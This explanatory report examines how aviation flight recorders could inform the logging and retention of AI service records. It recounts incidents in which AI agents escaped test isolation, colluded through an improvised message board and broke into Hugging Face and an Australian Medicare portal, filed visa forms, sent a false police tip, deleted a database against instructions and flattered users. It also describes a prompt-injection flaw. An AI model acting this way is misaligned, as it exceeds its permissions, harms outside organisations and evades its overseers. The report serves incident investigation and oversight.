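# Flight Recorder Design for AI Service Logs: Overwriting, Triggered Preservation, Independence and Readout

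## How does a flight recorder work, and what would an AI service record?

A flight recorder continuously stores data about an aircraft so that investigators can reconstruct what happened before an accident. Large commercial aircraft carry two, a flight data recorder and a cockpit voice recorder. Most people know them as black boxes. Since 2017, researchers have proposed equivalents for robots and AI systems. In 2026, several developers released "flight recorders" for AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by operating other software.

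An AI service, like an airline, generates records that almost nobody will ever read, but once in a while a small part of them becomes the only evidence of what went wrong. A large AI service, however, handles millions of sessions a day, where a session is one continuous interaction between a user or program and the service, lasting anywhere from one message to days of agent work. The people in the records are mostly members of the public, who have not accepted recording as part of their job, as pilots have. An AI service can also do harm without an obvious event like a crash, so nobody may notice for weeks. Some flight recorder mechanisms may work under these conditions and others may not, which is a reason to examine each one before copying it.

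### The recorders on an aircraft

The flight data recorder stores measurements such as altitude, airspeed, control positions and autopilot mode, each sampled at a regular rate. The cockpit voice recorder stores sound on four channels: one for each pilot, one for other crew, and one for a microphone that picks up the whole cockpit, according to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Backgrounder* (2020). Investigators can often work out engine speed, system failures and the timing of events from the background noise this microphone picks up, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR) and Flight Data Recorders (FDR)*. They can establish what the aircraft did from the measurements, and the voices give them some idea of what the crew thought was happening, which no sensor measures.

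Neither recorder has room for an aircraft's whole working life, so both use loop recording, in which new data overwrite the oldest once the memory is full. The data recorder always holds at least the last 25 hours. Voice recorders have typically held two hours, though newer ones also hold 25. The amounts of data are tiny by present standards. According to Grossi's *Aviation Recorder Overview* (2006), most tape-based data recorders stored 64 twelve-bit words per second. That is 96 bytes per second, or under 9 megabytes for 25 hours.

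A recorder that loops helps an investigator only if something stops it before it overwrites the evidence. When the US Federal Aviation Administration studied voice recorders in 1960, the proposed capabilities included keeping the last 30 minutes of conversation and stopping the recorder in a crash so that it would not overwrite that conversation.

The recording must then survive a crash. Most early American recorders sat near the cockpit or in a wheel well, where fire and impact wrecked the recording medium, so the regulator had them moved towards the tail. The current standard requires a recorder to withstand a shock of 3,400 times the force of gravity, an hour in a 1,100 °C fire, and 30 days at the pressure of seawater 20,000 feet deep. IEEE's *Flight recording* treats this survivability as the feature that separates a flight recorder from the data loggers companies fit to vehicle fleets.

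After an accident in the United States, the NTSB takes both recorders to its laboratory in Washington. If they are intact, staff download the data with the manufacturer's hardware and software. If not, they may have to repair the memory unit and mount it in a matching recorder, or read the chips one by one and reassemble the data with the manufacturer's help. After a UPS freighter crashed in Louisville, investigators recovered the audio from a badly charred voice recorder. Tom's Hardware reported that it included a repeating bell, which began about 37 seconds after the crew called for takeoff thrust and continued until the recording ended 25 seconds later. A committee, usually with members from the regulator, the airline, the manufacturers and the pilots' union, listens to the voice recording and writes a transcript. The NTSB makes the relevant parts of the transcript public, but Congress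 has forbidden it to release the audio.

Many airlines also fit a third device, the quick access recorder, which they use for routine safety analysis. It records in much the same way as the mandatory flight data recorder, and Grossi writes that most early models stored far more parameters. It is not required to survive a crash, though some have. It lets the airline pull data off the aircraft easily and look for problems before they cause an accident. When a British Airways 747 bound for Bangkok suffered an elevator movement that the pilots had not commanded, data from its quick access recorder led Boeing to change the design of a valve on every 747 in service. The NTSB's *Install Crash Resistant Recorders* says that regular analysis of recorded flights can help operators prevent crashes.

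Aviation therefore uses two kinds of recorder. Outside investigators rarely need the armoured flight recorder, but they depend on it when they do. The airline reads the more fragile quick access recorder all the time. The ordinary logs of an AI service, which engineers keep for debugging and billing, are much more like the quick access recorder, so calling them a black box overstates how well they are protected.

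### Four choices in one box

An airliner's flight recorder combines four design features in one device. Overwriting determines how long old data survive. A trigger is a condition that exempts chosen records from routine deletion, and on an aircraft the trigger is the crash itself. Recorder independence is the degree to which the recorded system and its operator cannot stop, alter or delete the record. Readout turns stored data into a form that an investigator can interpret. These features can exist separately, and other records that accident investigators use have some of them without the others.

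According to Grossi, the authorities keep recordings of radio traffic between pilots and air traffic controllers for 30 days, then overwrite them unless someone sets a recording aside after an accident. The trigger for preservation is therefore a person's decision, made within a month. The recordings have no armour because they are kept on the ground and don't need it. They are also out of reach of the aircraft and the airline, which makes them more independent of both than anything on board.

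Engine computers offer a nearly opposite combination. In 1991 a Lauda Air Boeing 767 broke up over Thailand, and fire destroyed the tape in its flight data recorder. Investigators turned to the electronic engine controls, which saved a snapshot of a few values whenever they detected a fault. The memory reached back 390 hours, over 95 flights, far beyond the 25 hours of a flight data recorder. For the left engine, whose thrust reverser had deployed in flight, it supplied fault messages along with altitude, airspeed and thrust. The right engine's controls had detected no fault on that flight and yielded little. Triggering without continuous recording needs very little memory, but it captures nothing about faults that nobody anticipated. The memory also wasn't independent, since it belonged to the system under investigation, and reading it required the manufacturer's laboratory and proprietary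 software.

Even armoured recorders can depend on the aircraft for power. When Swissair flight 111 crashed off Nova Scotia in 1998, both of its recorders had stopped nearly six minutes before impact because they had lost electricity from the aircraft. Grossi places the case in a long series of investigations hampered by power loss. American and Canadian investigators later recommended a separate power supply that would last ten minutes.

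AI companies can also combine these features in different ways and still truthfully say that they record their systems. One company might delete all its logs after 30 days, with no trigger to save any of them. Another might keep everything for years in a database that its own engineers can edit. A third might deposit sealed copies with an outside body that has no software to interpret them.

### The path of a request

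Suppose a customer asks a travel company's AI assistant to move a flight to the next day. At least two organisations are involved, the developer that built the model and the deployer that uses it in a product, which here is the travel company. The request passes through several systems, and at each one someone can record information that others cannot.

The customer has the message and whatever appeared on the screen. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that users may also be the only ones who know some details of the set-up, such as which permissions they gave an agent or what software their computer runs.

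The message goes next to the deployer's application. Its code, called the harness or scaffolding, adds standing instructions (the system prompt), the earlier conversation and perhaps the customer's booking, and sends everything to the model. When the model replies with a request to use a tool, the harness carries it out. Darinor's *How to Build an Agent Audit Trail Before You Need It* (2026), a security company's guide, argues that this is the one layer that handles everything worth capturing. It also recommends that the deployer keep its own copy, because the developer's copy expires on the developer's schedule (after 30 days under OpenAI's published defaults), and under a zero data retention arrangement the developer stores no prompts or outputs after processing, with certain exceptions. That advice is sound, but a harness log would be incomplete, because much of what happens on the model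 server never reaches the harness, and neither do many of the effects on outside systems.

Deployers may actually log much less. *The Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), a practitioner's blog post on tianpan.co, describes a team that opens its logs after a mishap and finds tool calls with truncated arguments, only the latest user message, and no record of which model version ran. The provider had pointed the same model name at a newer version. This is an illustration, not a survey, but every gap in the logs comes from an ordinary default setting.

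Between the application and the model there is often a gateway, a server that checks credentials, meters usage and routes each call. The deployer, the developer or a separate vendor may run it. A recorder at the gateway captures what crossed the network. *NovaFabric* (Seyedkazemi Ardebili, 2026) describes the closest published design, an open-source agent recorder that intercepts calls to models and tools and stores what the agent sent, regardless of what the agent's own framework reported. By default it "fails open", meaning that the agent carries on if the recorder breaks. Aircraft also keep flying when their recorders stop, as Swissair 111 did. Failing open can leave a gap in the record just when the system is misbehaving, and an investigator has to be able to tell a gap from a period with no calls.

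The model server belongs to the developer or to a cloud company that hosts the model. A recorder on this server can capture the exact model version, the sampling settings that control randomness, the results of any safety filters, and the model's reasoning text, which developers may pass on to customers only in part or in summary. Only a recorder on this server can capture activations, the numbers that the model computes internally for each token (a word or a piece of one).

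Tools come next, here a flight search and a booking function. Their logs can hold the arguments, the result, any error, and the state before and after the call. Who owns those logs depends on who runs the tool. Ezell and colleagues give the example of OpenAI's Operator agent, which used its own browser instead of the user's, so the developer could obtain details that would otherwise have stayed on the user's machine.

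The last source of records is the outside systems where the action takes effect, such as the airline's reservation database, the bank or the mail server. These systems keep their own logs, which the AI company usually doesn't control. Like air traffic recordings, the logs are made elsewhere for other reasons and are hard for the recorded system to alter. However, they may show only that a certain account changed a booking, not whether a person or a model made the change.

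No one along this path has a complete record, so investigators have to combine several. On aircraft, they line up recordings using events that appear in more than one, such as a radio transmission, because the two recorders are only required to keep relative time. An AI service can make this matching easier, with little extra work, by giving each session an identifier and including it in every log. Without one, it could be impossible to match a tool call at 14:03:07 to one of several thousand sessions active in that second.

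### From a kilobyte to a petabyte

These records differ greatly in size, which limits what a service can keep. The figures below are a rough illustration. They assume a session with 5,000 tokens of conversation at four bytes each, plus ten tool calls that each return five kilobytes of text. They also assume a model with 70 billion parameters, 80 layers and a width of 8,192, with two bytes for each number. Leading models may well be larger.

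| Record | One session | A million sessions |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata: time, account, model name, token counts | about 1 kB | 1 GB |
| Conversation: instructions, messages, reasoning, outputs | 20 kB | 20 GB |
| Tool calls and their results | 50 kB | 50 GB |
| Configuration and model version | a short identifier | one shared copy, about 140 GB |
| Activations, one vector per token per layer | 23 GB | 23 PB |

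A transcript, the full text of a session, includes both the conversation and the tool traffic. A million sessions take up 70 gigabytes, which is cheap to store, so a company that deletes transcripts quickly is probably doing so more for privacy than to save disk space. An agent that works from screenshots would increase the figure in the tool row by a factor of a hundred or more.

Each token produces 80 × 8,192 × 2 bytes of activations, or 1.3 megabytes. The 25-hour tape from an older airliner would hold the activations for six tokens, or six short words at best. No service of any size could record activations for every session.

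A developer rarely has to store the activations. With the complete transcript and the same model weights, it can run the text through the model again and recompute them, apart from small numerical differences between machines. The version identifier in the configuration row takes up only a few dozen bytes, but together with one archived copy of the weights it can replace petabytes of stored activations. This doesn't work if the log gives only a model name that now points to a newer model, if the developer has deleted the old weights, or if a logging tool cut the transcript short.

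### What investigators need and seldom get

Ezell and colleagues take the investigator's perspective and sort the causes of an agent incident into three groups. System factors come from how the developer built the agent, such as its training data or system prompt. Contextual factors come from the situation, such as an unclear task, a broken tool or a web page with hostile instructions. Cognitive errors are failures to notice, understand, decide or act correctly. They use this last label to describe observable behaviour, without assuming that a model thinks as people do.

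From this they derive three kinds of information that investigators need. Activity logs hold the inputs and outputs of the model and of each surrounding component, including filters and parsing code. System documentation and access include the version, settings, change history and, in serious cases, supervised access to the model itself. Tool information covers what each tool could do and what state it was in. They say a user's prompt mainly helps to identify contextual factors, while reasoning text and the record of the model's actions can help to identify causes of every kind. They also acknowledge that reasoning text does not always reflect the computation that produced an answer, so investigators cannot assume it explains what the model did.

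Most of this should stay private, and the proposal doesn't ask for it to be published. An incident report would contain the exact version, basic facts about the tools and redacted extracts from the logs. The developer and deployer would keep the complete logs and give them to investigators on request.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers disclosed in 2025, shows the limits of public information. An attacker could send an email with hidden instructions, and Copilot would leak confidential data when it processed the email, without the user clicking anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw. Ezell and colleagues could tell from the public advisories that the safeguards around the model had caught neither the malicious input nor the harmful output. They could not tell whether the model had mistaken the hidden text for a genuine request or had recognised it as foreign and complied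 anyway. Those two failures need different fixes, and to distinguish them an investigator would want the email, the intermediate prompts and the reasoning text. Ezell and colleagues did not see these records, so the case does not show whether the records would have settled the question.

Public incident databases can't fill the gap because they rely on news articles and voluntary submissions, whose writers have no access to the logs. The companies with access face privacy duties, uncertain liability and little reward for publishing their failures, and they may have deleted the data by the time anyone asks. Little had improved by 2026, when *The Agent Incident Registry* compared four general incident resources and found that only one, the AI Incident Database, recorded even partially how an agent had failed.

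### From robots to agents

The proposal to put flight recorders in intelligent machines came from robotics. In *The case for an ethical black box*, Winfield and Jirotka (2017) argued that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal state. They called the box "ethical" because they thought it would be unethical to go without one. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (2017) took up the idea and listed the open questions: which data to record, how often, over what time window, and how to protect privacy. All but the first are still the hard questions for AI services.

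*Robot Accident Investigation* (Winfield, Winkle and colleagues, 2020) tests the idea with a fictional accident in which an elderly woman, Rose, falls at home and her care robot fails to call for help. Investigators extract 24 hours of data from the robot's recorder and find no trace of the fall. The data does show that the robot kept losing its connection to the home's sensors and repeatedly asked aloud for help with the problem. Some of the robot's own sensors were also producing faulty data. The recorder could not have explained these faults, but a cleaner testified to wiping the robot down with disinfectant every week. The robot had not caused the accident, and the most useful finding from its recorder was that the fall was missing from the data.

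*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, van Maris and colleagues, 2022) turned the proposal into a draft standard. The recorder holds a fixed number of records and overwrites the oldest. Data flow only from robot to recorder, so the recorder cannot affect the robot. Winfield and colleagues also wanted robots to answer users who ask "Why did you just do that?", but they noticed that a robot would have to read its own recorder to answer, which breaks the one-way rule. Any AI agent with access to its own logs raises the same difficulty.

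Meanwhile, the idea spread beyond robots. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) cited flight data recorders as a precedent for audit trails in AI and recommended that these trails cover a system's design and training as well as its operation. In 2021, Falco, Shneiderman and colleagues made such trails one of three principles for auditing highly automated systems in *Governing AI Safety through Independent Audits*. Their co-authors included Winfield, Jirotka and Christopher Hart, a former NTSB chairman. The paper said that the field needed a standard specification for a black box and an established process for investigating accidents, and had neither. Independent auditing has also been slow to develop. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (2026), a review of audits of whole AI systems, found that most had no external auditor and that fewer than 5% of the studies referred to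 an established standard.

The AI recorders of 2026 come mainly from software engineers and security companies, and they focus on agents. In March the security company Vorlon began selling a product called AI Agent Flight Recorder (Knowles, 2026, *Vorlon launches tools for AI agent security response*). The same month, *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposed a structured record of an agent's reasoning, for cases such as when an unsupervised agent changes its plan while diagnosing a database failure. In August technology companies proposed a shared scheme for reporting agent incidents. Justin Boitano of Nvidia compared it to NASA's aviation safety reporting system, which has access to flight recorder data, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). The comparison holds only if AI companies already have recorders, because they can report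 in detail only what they have kept.

*A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) responds to an actual incident. Investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, had found that some 1,200 agents had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The paper concludes that evidence about agents should not depend solely on records in an environment that the agents can influence, and proposes an external, tamper-evident log, in which later changes can be detected. Robot designers had worried that a recorder might disturb the robot, whereas the concern here is that agents might interfere with the record.

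NovaFabric, the network-level recorder, comes closest to a complete package. It seals each run of an agent into a directory of files that someone can later inspect, compare with another run and, within stated limits, replay. Seyedkazemi Ardebili intends it for "every important AI-agent execution". An AI service would therefore have to choose which sessions to record before anyone knew which would be important, whereas an airline's recorders run on every flight.

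## When does an AI incident begin and end if nothing crashes?

When an aircraft crashes, investigators immediately know which recording they need, because the crash has a known time and place and usually ends the recording. The airline and the authorities generally hear of the crash within hours, without having to look for it.

A crash gives investigators a fixed point to work backwards from, though the accident usually began earlier. The investigators of the Lauda Air disaster had engine data going back 390 hours. A crash also keeps the detection delay short, which is the time between an event and when someone who can preserve its record learns of it. In AI incidents this delay can run to months. It can also differ between organisations that hold different parts of the record, since one may learn of the incident long before it tells the others.

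### Many agents, two investigations

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had meant to isolate the agents from the internet, but they got out and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform, to look for material that would help them with the test. They ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and copied four private code repositories.

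OpenAI's technical report on the incident includes a table of events timed to the minute, but it is hard to decide which event marks the beginning. The earliest was on April 20, when an agent first wrote a file of its own to Artifactory, an internal server that was supposed to supply agents with software packages. On May 12 an agent left a note on the server asking other agents to upload a file it needed. Other agents found such notes the next day and began to write their own, turning the server into a message board. On May 26 agents used the server to reach the open internet. They reached it again on July 8, after OpenAI had rebuilt the server, and between July 11 and 13 they were inside Hugging Face's production systems. They went from running code on a single machine to administrative access across several clusters in under 13 hours.

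For Hugging Face, the incident clearly took place in July, but explaining how the agents came to cooperate requires going back at least to May 12. That first note was close to harmless. The agents posted with credentials OpenAI had given them and exploited no flaw to do it. A reviewer who read the note that afternoon would have had little reason to preserve it as the start of an attack on another company.

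The date of detection is equally hard to pin down. Around May 26, an internal team saw an agent using the message board and agents accessing the internet without permission. On June 27, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to a cybersecurity test that was using the server as a message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. Late on July 4, the agents' traffic knocked out the server. The next day, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it, so they took it offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. Testing resumed on July 7. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet appreciate that the message board existed or why it mattered.

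People at OpenAI therefore knew pieces of the story 14, 46 and 54 days after the first note. The company dates its detection of the incident to July 19 (day 68), when its monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on the same server. That alert was about agents attacking OpenAI's own infrastructure. OpenAI says this attack played no part in the break-in at Hugging Face, so it was partly luck that the alert led the company to the break-in.

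Hugging Face had meanwhile been investigating by itself and had published its first disclosure on July 16. OpenAI got in touch the following day as a worried customer, to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. (Willison, in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, puts this first contact on July 16.)

OpenAI and Hugging Face discovered on July 20, by comparing records, that they were investigating the same incident. OpenAI's responders had preserved files from an outside storage account that the agents had been using. The files included Hugging Face credentials, so the responders asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them during its own response, and its investigators had also found the storage account and the address of OpenAI's server. Hugging Face had a good record of what the intruder did to its systems, but not of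 the instructions and reasoning behind those actions. OpenAI had records from the agents' side, but until that day it had not known where to look for the damage.

Neither side had an enormous amount of evidence. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 attacker actions, which the company analysed with its own AI agents. Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* gives the later count as 17,613 actions, from the first that Hugging Face could recover on July 9 until it cut off access on July 13. At a generous ten kilobytes per action, the whole log would come to about 176 megabytes. On OpenAI's side, METR and Redwood Research counted about 70,000 messages and files, and OpenAI's responders had to disable 311 repositories that had carried messages. Storage wasn't the obstacle, but the relevant records were scattered among a great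 many evaluation and training runs, most of which had nothing to do with Hugging Face.

Piecing them together took weeks. Hugging Face published a detailed reconstruction on July 27. By then OpenAI had offered seven bullet points, according to the title of Forlini (2026), *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*. OpenAI published its full account on August 26, the same day that two independent research firms released reports, according to Forlini (2026), *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Even a careful reconstruction has limits. Dubach points out that something may still have left the environment even if investigators find no bulk extraction in the logs they reviewed.

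The end of the incident is not obvious either. Hugging Face shut the agents out on July 13. OpenAI began stopping the test on July 19 and had blocked it by the next day, halted all training and use of the research model on July 25, and found and shut down one more version from the same family on July 29. Also on July 19, agents running a different model found keys and code that the earlier agents had left on the server and used them to regain administrator access. A session's log can close normally while something the agent made remains on a shared machine, where another agent can use it. Anyone who preserved only the sessions from July 11 to 13 would have missed both the cause of the incident and what followed.

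### Found months later, in old transcripts

OpenAI's agents at least broke a server, which made people look. Anthropic found several incidents only because it went back and read old transcripts.

Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed its Claude models could have reached the internet. On July 30, 2026, it disclosed that the models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three real organisations. Fortune (2026) reported that none of the three had noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach one of them. In August, staff assembling transcripts to share with METR found another set with internet access that the scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January.

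That prompted a much larger search, which Anthropic describes in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). The search covered roughly 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2%, for signs of internet access, such as web addresses. Claude then reviewed those. The search turned up the same four incidents and no others of similar severity.

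The January transcripts had been in storage for six to eight months before anyone knew what was in them. The first search missed them because it didn't cover them, not because anyone misread them. Plane crash investigators know which flight to examine, but here someone had to guess which tests might have had a live connection, and guessed wrong.

Anthropic's next disclosure, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), came on October 9. It covers behaviour the company considers much less serious than the break-ins, such as submitting sensitive forms on real websites and getting round restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee. These cases therefore don't contradict the result of the company's September search. Anthropic chose not to name the organisations involved, partly at their request.

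A State Department official said that an Anthropic model under test had submitted one visa application in May and 19 in August, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026), as relayed in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure* (Aydogan, 2026). The model had used the public form on the department's website. Anthropic told the department on October 8. The applications were incomplete and the department had processed none of them, according to *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026). Stan also describes a tip about a murder case that another Claude model sent to the Philadelphia police without a name or contact details. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description.

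It is unknown when Anthropic first noticed the visa forms. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) attributes the discovery of the wider pattern to transcript reviews. That would fit how Anthropic found the January break-in, but the report has too little detail to support much. The dates do establish that the State Department was not told about the May form for between 130 and 160 days, and about the August forms for between 38 and 68 days.

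The department had the visa applications all along, but incomplete applications must be common on a public website, and a clerk would see little in one to suggest that a machine had filed it. The same goes for an anonymous tip to the police. The outside organisation had a record of the effect, but only the developer, which had a record of the cause, could connect the two. Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, traces the first action of a new White House task force to the visa applications. The resulting demand that companies report such incidents is an attempt to address this imbalance.

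OpenAI's breach of an Australian government website shows how the delays add up. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) sets out the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament. Someone had asked an internal OpenAI agent to research medical spending. Early on June 19, Australian time, after failing to get non-public data from another agency, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieved both public and non-public data. (The prime minister dated the access to June 18, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access* (2026). It was still June 18 in the United States.)

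OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a retrospective review of what the company called "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", so detection took at most 54 days. OpenAI took at least another 29 days to tell Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. On September 10 it emailed an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, where the message went unread for almost 36 hours. Staff confirmed the vulnerability on September 15, and the prime minister's office heard nine days after the email. By September 24 the prime minister was publicly complaining that OpenAI had taken too long, according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

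The prime minister complained about courtesy and public accountability, but the delay also matters for evidence. OpenAI's delay in disclosing the incident added to Services Australia's delay in detecting it. The agency had no reason to set aside the portal's logs from June until September 11, when they were already 84 days old. OpenAI wrote that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records or personal information, and it offered supporting evidence. To check this independently, an investigator would need the portal's own logs from that morning in June, if they still existed. Keeping the logs for 30 or even 60 days would not have been enough here.

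### Months of conversation with one person

In all these cases, an agent did something it had no permission to do, and whoever found the right transcript could identify the act. When harm builds up through conversation, there may be no definite act to identify.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His father, looking for an explanation, found the conversations on Adam's phone. They filled more than 3,000 pages when printed. On August 26, Adam's parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco in *Raine v. OpenAI*, alleging that the chatbot had become his closest confidant, drawn him away from his family and helped him plan his death.

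The incident began later than the homework questions of September. The parents allege in their complaint that OpenAI's moderation software flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm content, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. If that is right, OpenAI's software detected the danger almost immediately, message by message. We don't know when, or whether, anyone at OpenAI learned of it while he was alive. A flag shortens the detection delay only if someone reads it, because software can score a message without anyone deciding to keep it or act on it.

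The figures also suggest that an investigator would need all four months of conversations, because no single week shows the alarming rise over that period. A recorder that held only the last 30 days would have kept the worst conversations but lost the earlier ones needed to make sense of them. The full record survived in this case because ChatGPT normally keeps a consumer's conversations in the account until the user deletes them. If the son had deleted his conversations, his father might never have known to ask about them.

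The two sides now argue from largely the same conversations. OpenAI answered the complaint in November 2025. It denied causing the death, argued that the published excerpts lacked context, and submitted fuller transcripts to the court under seal. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had got around ChatGPT's safeguards, in breach of OpenAI's terms of use. His parents had by then amended their complaint to allege that OpenAI deliberately weakened its self-harm safeguards before his death, so the company's internal instructions to its models and the dates they changed are also part of the evidence. In November 2025 the case was heading for a jury trial, and no court had ruled on liability.

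Complete transcripts can show what the user and the model wrote, and in what order, but not how much the conversations contributed to a death. Similarly, a cockpit recording may show that a captain ignored a warning without showing why. But crash investigators can usually compare the recording with physical measurements from the same seconds, and no comparable measurements exist for a teenager's state of mind.

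### A change that no single user could see

The last case reverses the pattern. OpenAI could date its beginning exactly, and still no individual transcript would have revealed it.

On April 24, 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users and endorsed what they said, sometimes including their doubts, anger and impulsive plans. Users posted examples over the weekend, and by Sunday, April 27, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the model's system prompt that night and on Monday started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

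The update made flattering replies more frequent across hundreds of millions of users. A single flattering reply was not an incident, since models had flattered people before the update and some users like it. In a hypothetical case where 5% of replies were unduly flattering before an update and 8% after it, a reviewer would need to compare roughly 1,050 replies from each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the rise at the usual 5% significance level. A user or investigator with only one conversation could not detect it, even if that conversation had been preserved in perfect detail.

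The records that explained the episode were therefore those of how the model was trained and tested. In its post-mortem of May 2, OpenAI reported that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept sycophancy in check. The new version had done well in standard tests and in a small live trial, where users seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. An investigator would want the training changes, the trial results and the testers' remarks, most of which a recorder attached to user sessions would not capture. The start of the incident was clear to OpenAI, but it would have been invisible to a company that used the model in its own product and logged only an unchanged model name.

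### Incidents that do have a moment

Some AI incidents resemble crashes. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a production database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor trying out the product, although he had told it to make no further changes. The deletion happened at a particular time, in one session, and Lemkin found out quickly because the data were gone. Investigators have a similar starting point when an agent sends a payment to the wrong account or emails a confidential file to a stranger. The aviation method of keeping a record of the recent past and saving it when something breaks works well for these incidents.

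We can't tell from published incidents how common such cases are relative to the others. A deleted database is obvious, but the January break-in would not appear in any statistics if Anthropic had not searched its archives.

A clear moment of failure also may not show how long an incident has been going on. OpenAI's server failure on July 4 was about as close to a crash as anything in these cases. Responders took the machine out of service and preserved its storage within a day, as an air accident investigator would have wanted. They then fixed the faults they could see and allowed testing to resume on July 7, four days before the agents first broke into Hugging Face's production servers. From the outage, responders could tell that something had happened to the server, but not that the same agents had been writing to one another for nearly eight weeks.

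### How long detection and disclosure took

The table measures time from the earliest event directly related to each incident, which for the OpenAI agents is the first note in May. Disclosure means the first notice to an affected organisation or to the public, and the disclosure delay starts at detection. Where a source gives only a month or a latest possible date, the table gives the delay as a range or a limit.

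| Incident | Began | Detected | Delay to detection | First disclosed | Further delay to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents, seen from OpenAI | May 12, 2026 | July 19, by a monitoring tool | 68 days | July 20, to Hugging Face | 1 day |
| The same agents, seen from Hugging Face | July 9, 2026 | Exact date unknown; by July 13 | At most 4 days | July 16, to the public | At least 3 days |
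| Claude's January break-in | January 2026 | August, by Anthropic staff | 6 to 8 months | By September 9 | At most 39 days |
| Visa forms | May 2026 (one form), August (19) | Unknown | Unknown | October 8, to the State Department | Unknown |
| Medicare portal | June 19, 2026 | By August 12, in OpenAI's review | At most 54 days | September 10, to Services Australia | At least 29 days |
| *Raine v. OpenAI* | No clear start; flagged messages by December 2024 | By his father, after April 11, 2025; by OpenAI staff, unknown | Unknown for OpenAI | August 26, 2025, in the parents' lawsuit | Unknown for OpenAI |
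| GPT-4o sycophancy | April 24, 2025 | By April 27, by users and OpenAI | At most 3 days | April 27, to the public | None, or a few days at most |

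## Should an AI service overwrite its records, and after how long?

Aircraft recorders began to record over old sound because memory was scarce. The cockpit voice recorders that entered service in 1966 held 30 minutes of sound, so they had to reuse the same space many times on a long flight. AI companies have enough storage to keep the text of every conversation for a year, so they have to choose a retention window, the time between when a record is written and when it is routinely deleted.

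If an AI service overwrites its records too soon, an investigation may be impossible, since several AI incidents of 2025 and 2026 came to light only months after they began. For two decades, American air accident investigators lost recordings that were overwritten too soon, and the aviation regulator has only just lengthened the recording window.

### From two hours to 25

The new rule, FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026), describes how cockpit recordings are overwritten. A voice recorder starts when the aircraft powers up and stops when it powers down. A catastrophic accident cuts the power, which preserves the last two hours. After a less severe incident, the crew have to switch the recorder off by hand when they land. If they don't, it keeps recording over the evidence, at the gate or on the next flight.

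In July 2017 an Air Canada Airbus approaching San Francisco lined up with a taxiway instead of the runway. It descended below 100 feet and flew over aircraft on the taxiway before climbing away. By the time the airline's officials understood how serious this was, the recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. Investigators could still identify several safety problems, but they had no direct evidence of what the pilots had seen, said and decided.

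In a letter to the FAA, NTSB (2024) counted 33 other events in which a recorder had overwritten the relevant audio, either because the crew were slow to recognise a serious incident or because the aircraft kept flying for more than two hours afterwards. The NTSB had recommended 25-hour recorders in 2018, and it wrote that overwriting had since hampered at least 14 more investigations, bringing the total to at least 48. The 14 include seven runway incursions in 2023, three of which the NTSB marked "delayed notification", and the Alaska Airlines flight that suffered a rapid decompression in January 2024.

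In each of these losses, a working recorder kept running after the incident, and people found out too late to stop it. AI services also keep running after an incident, and their operators often find out much later than an airline would.

The FAA published its final rule on 25-hour cockpit voice recorders on February 2, 2026, and corrected typographical errors in May with *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction* (2026). According to the FAA's August notice to operators, *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, the requirement already covers airliners built since May 16, 2025. It will extend to other newly built aircraft in 2027 and 2029, depending on weight. A law Congress passed in 2024 requires existing airliners to have 25-hour recorders by May 16, 2030. Europe has required them on new heavy aircraft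 since 2021.

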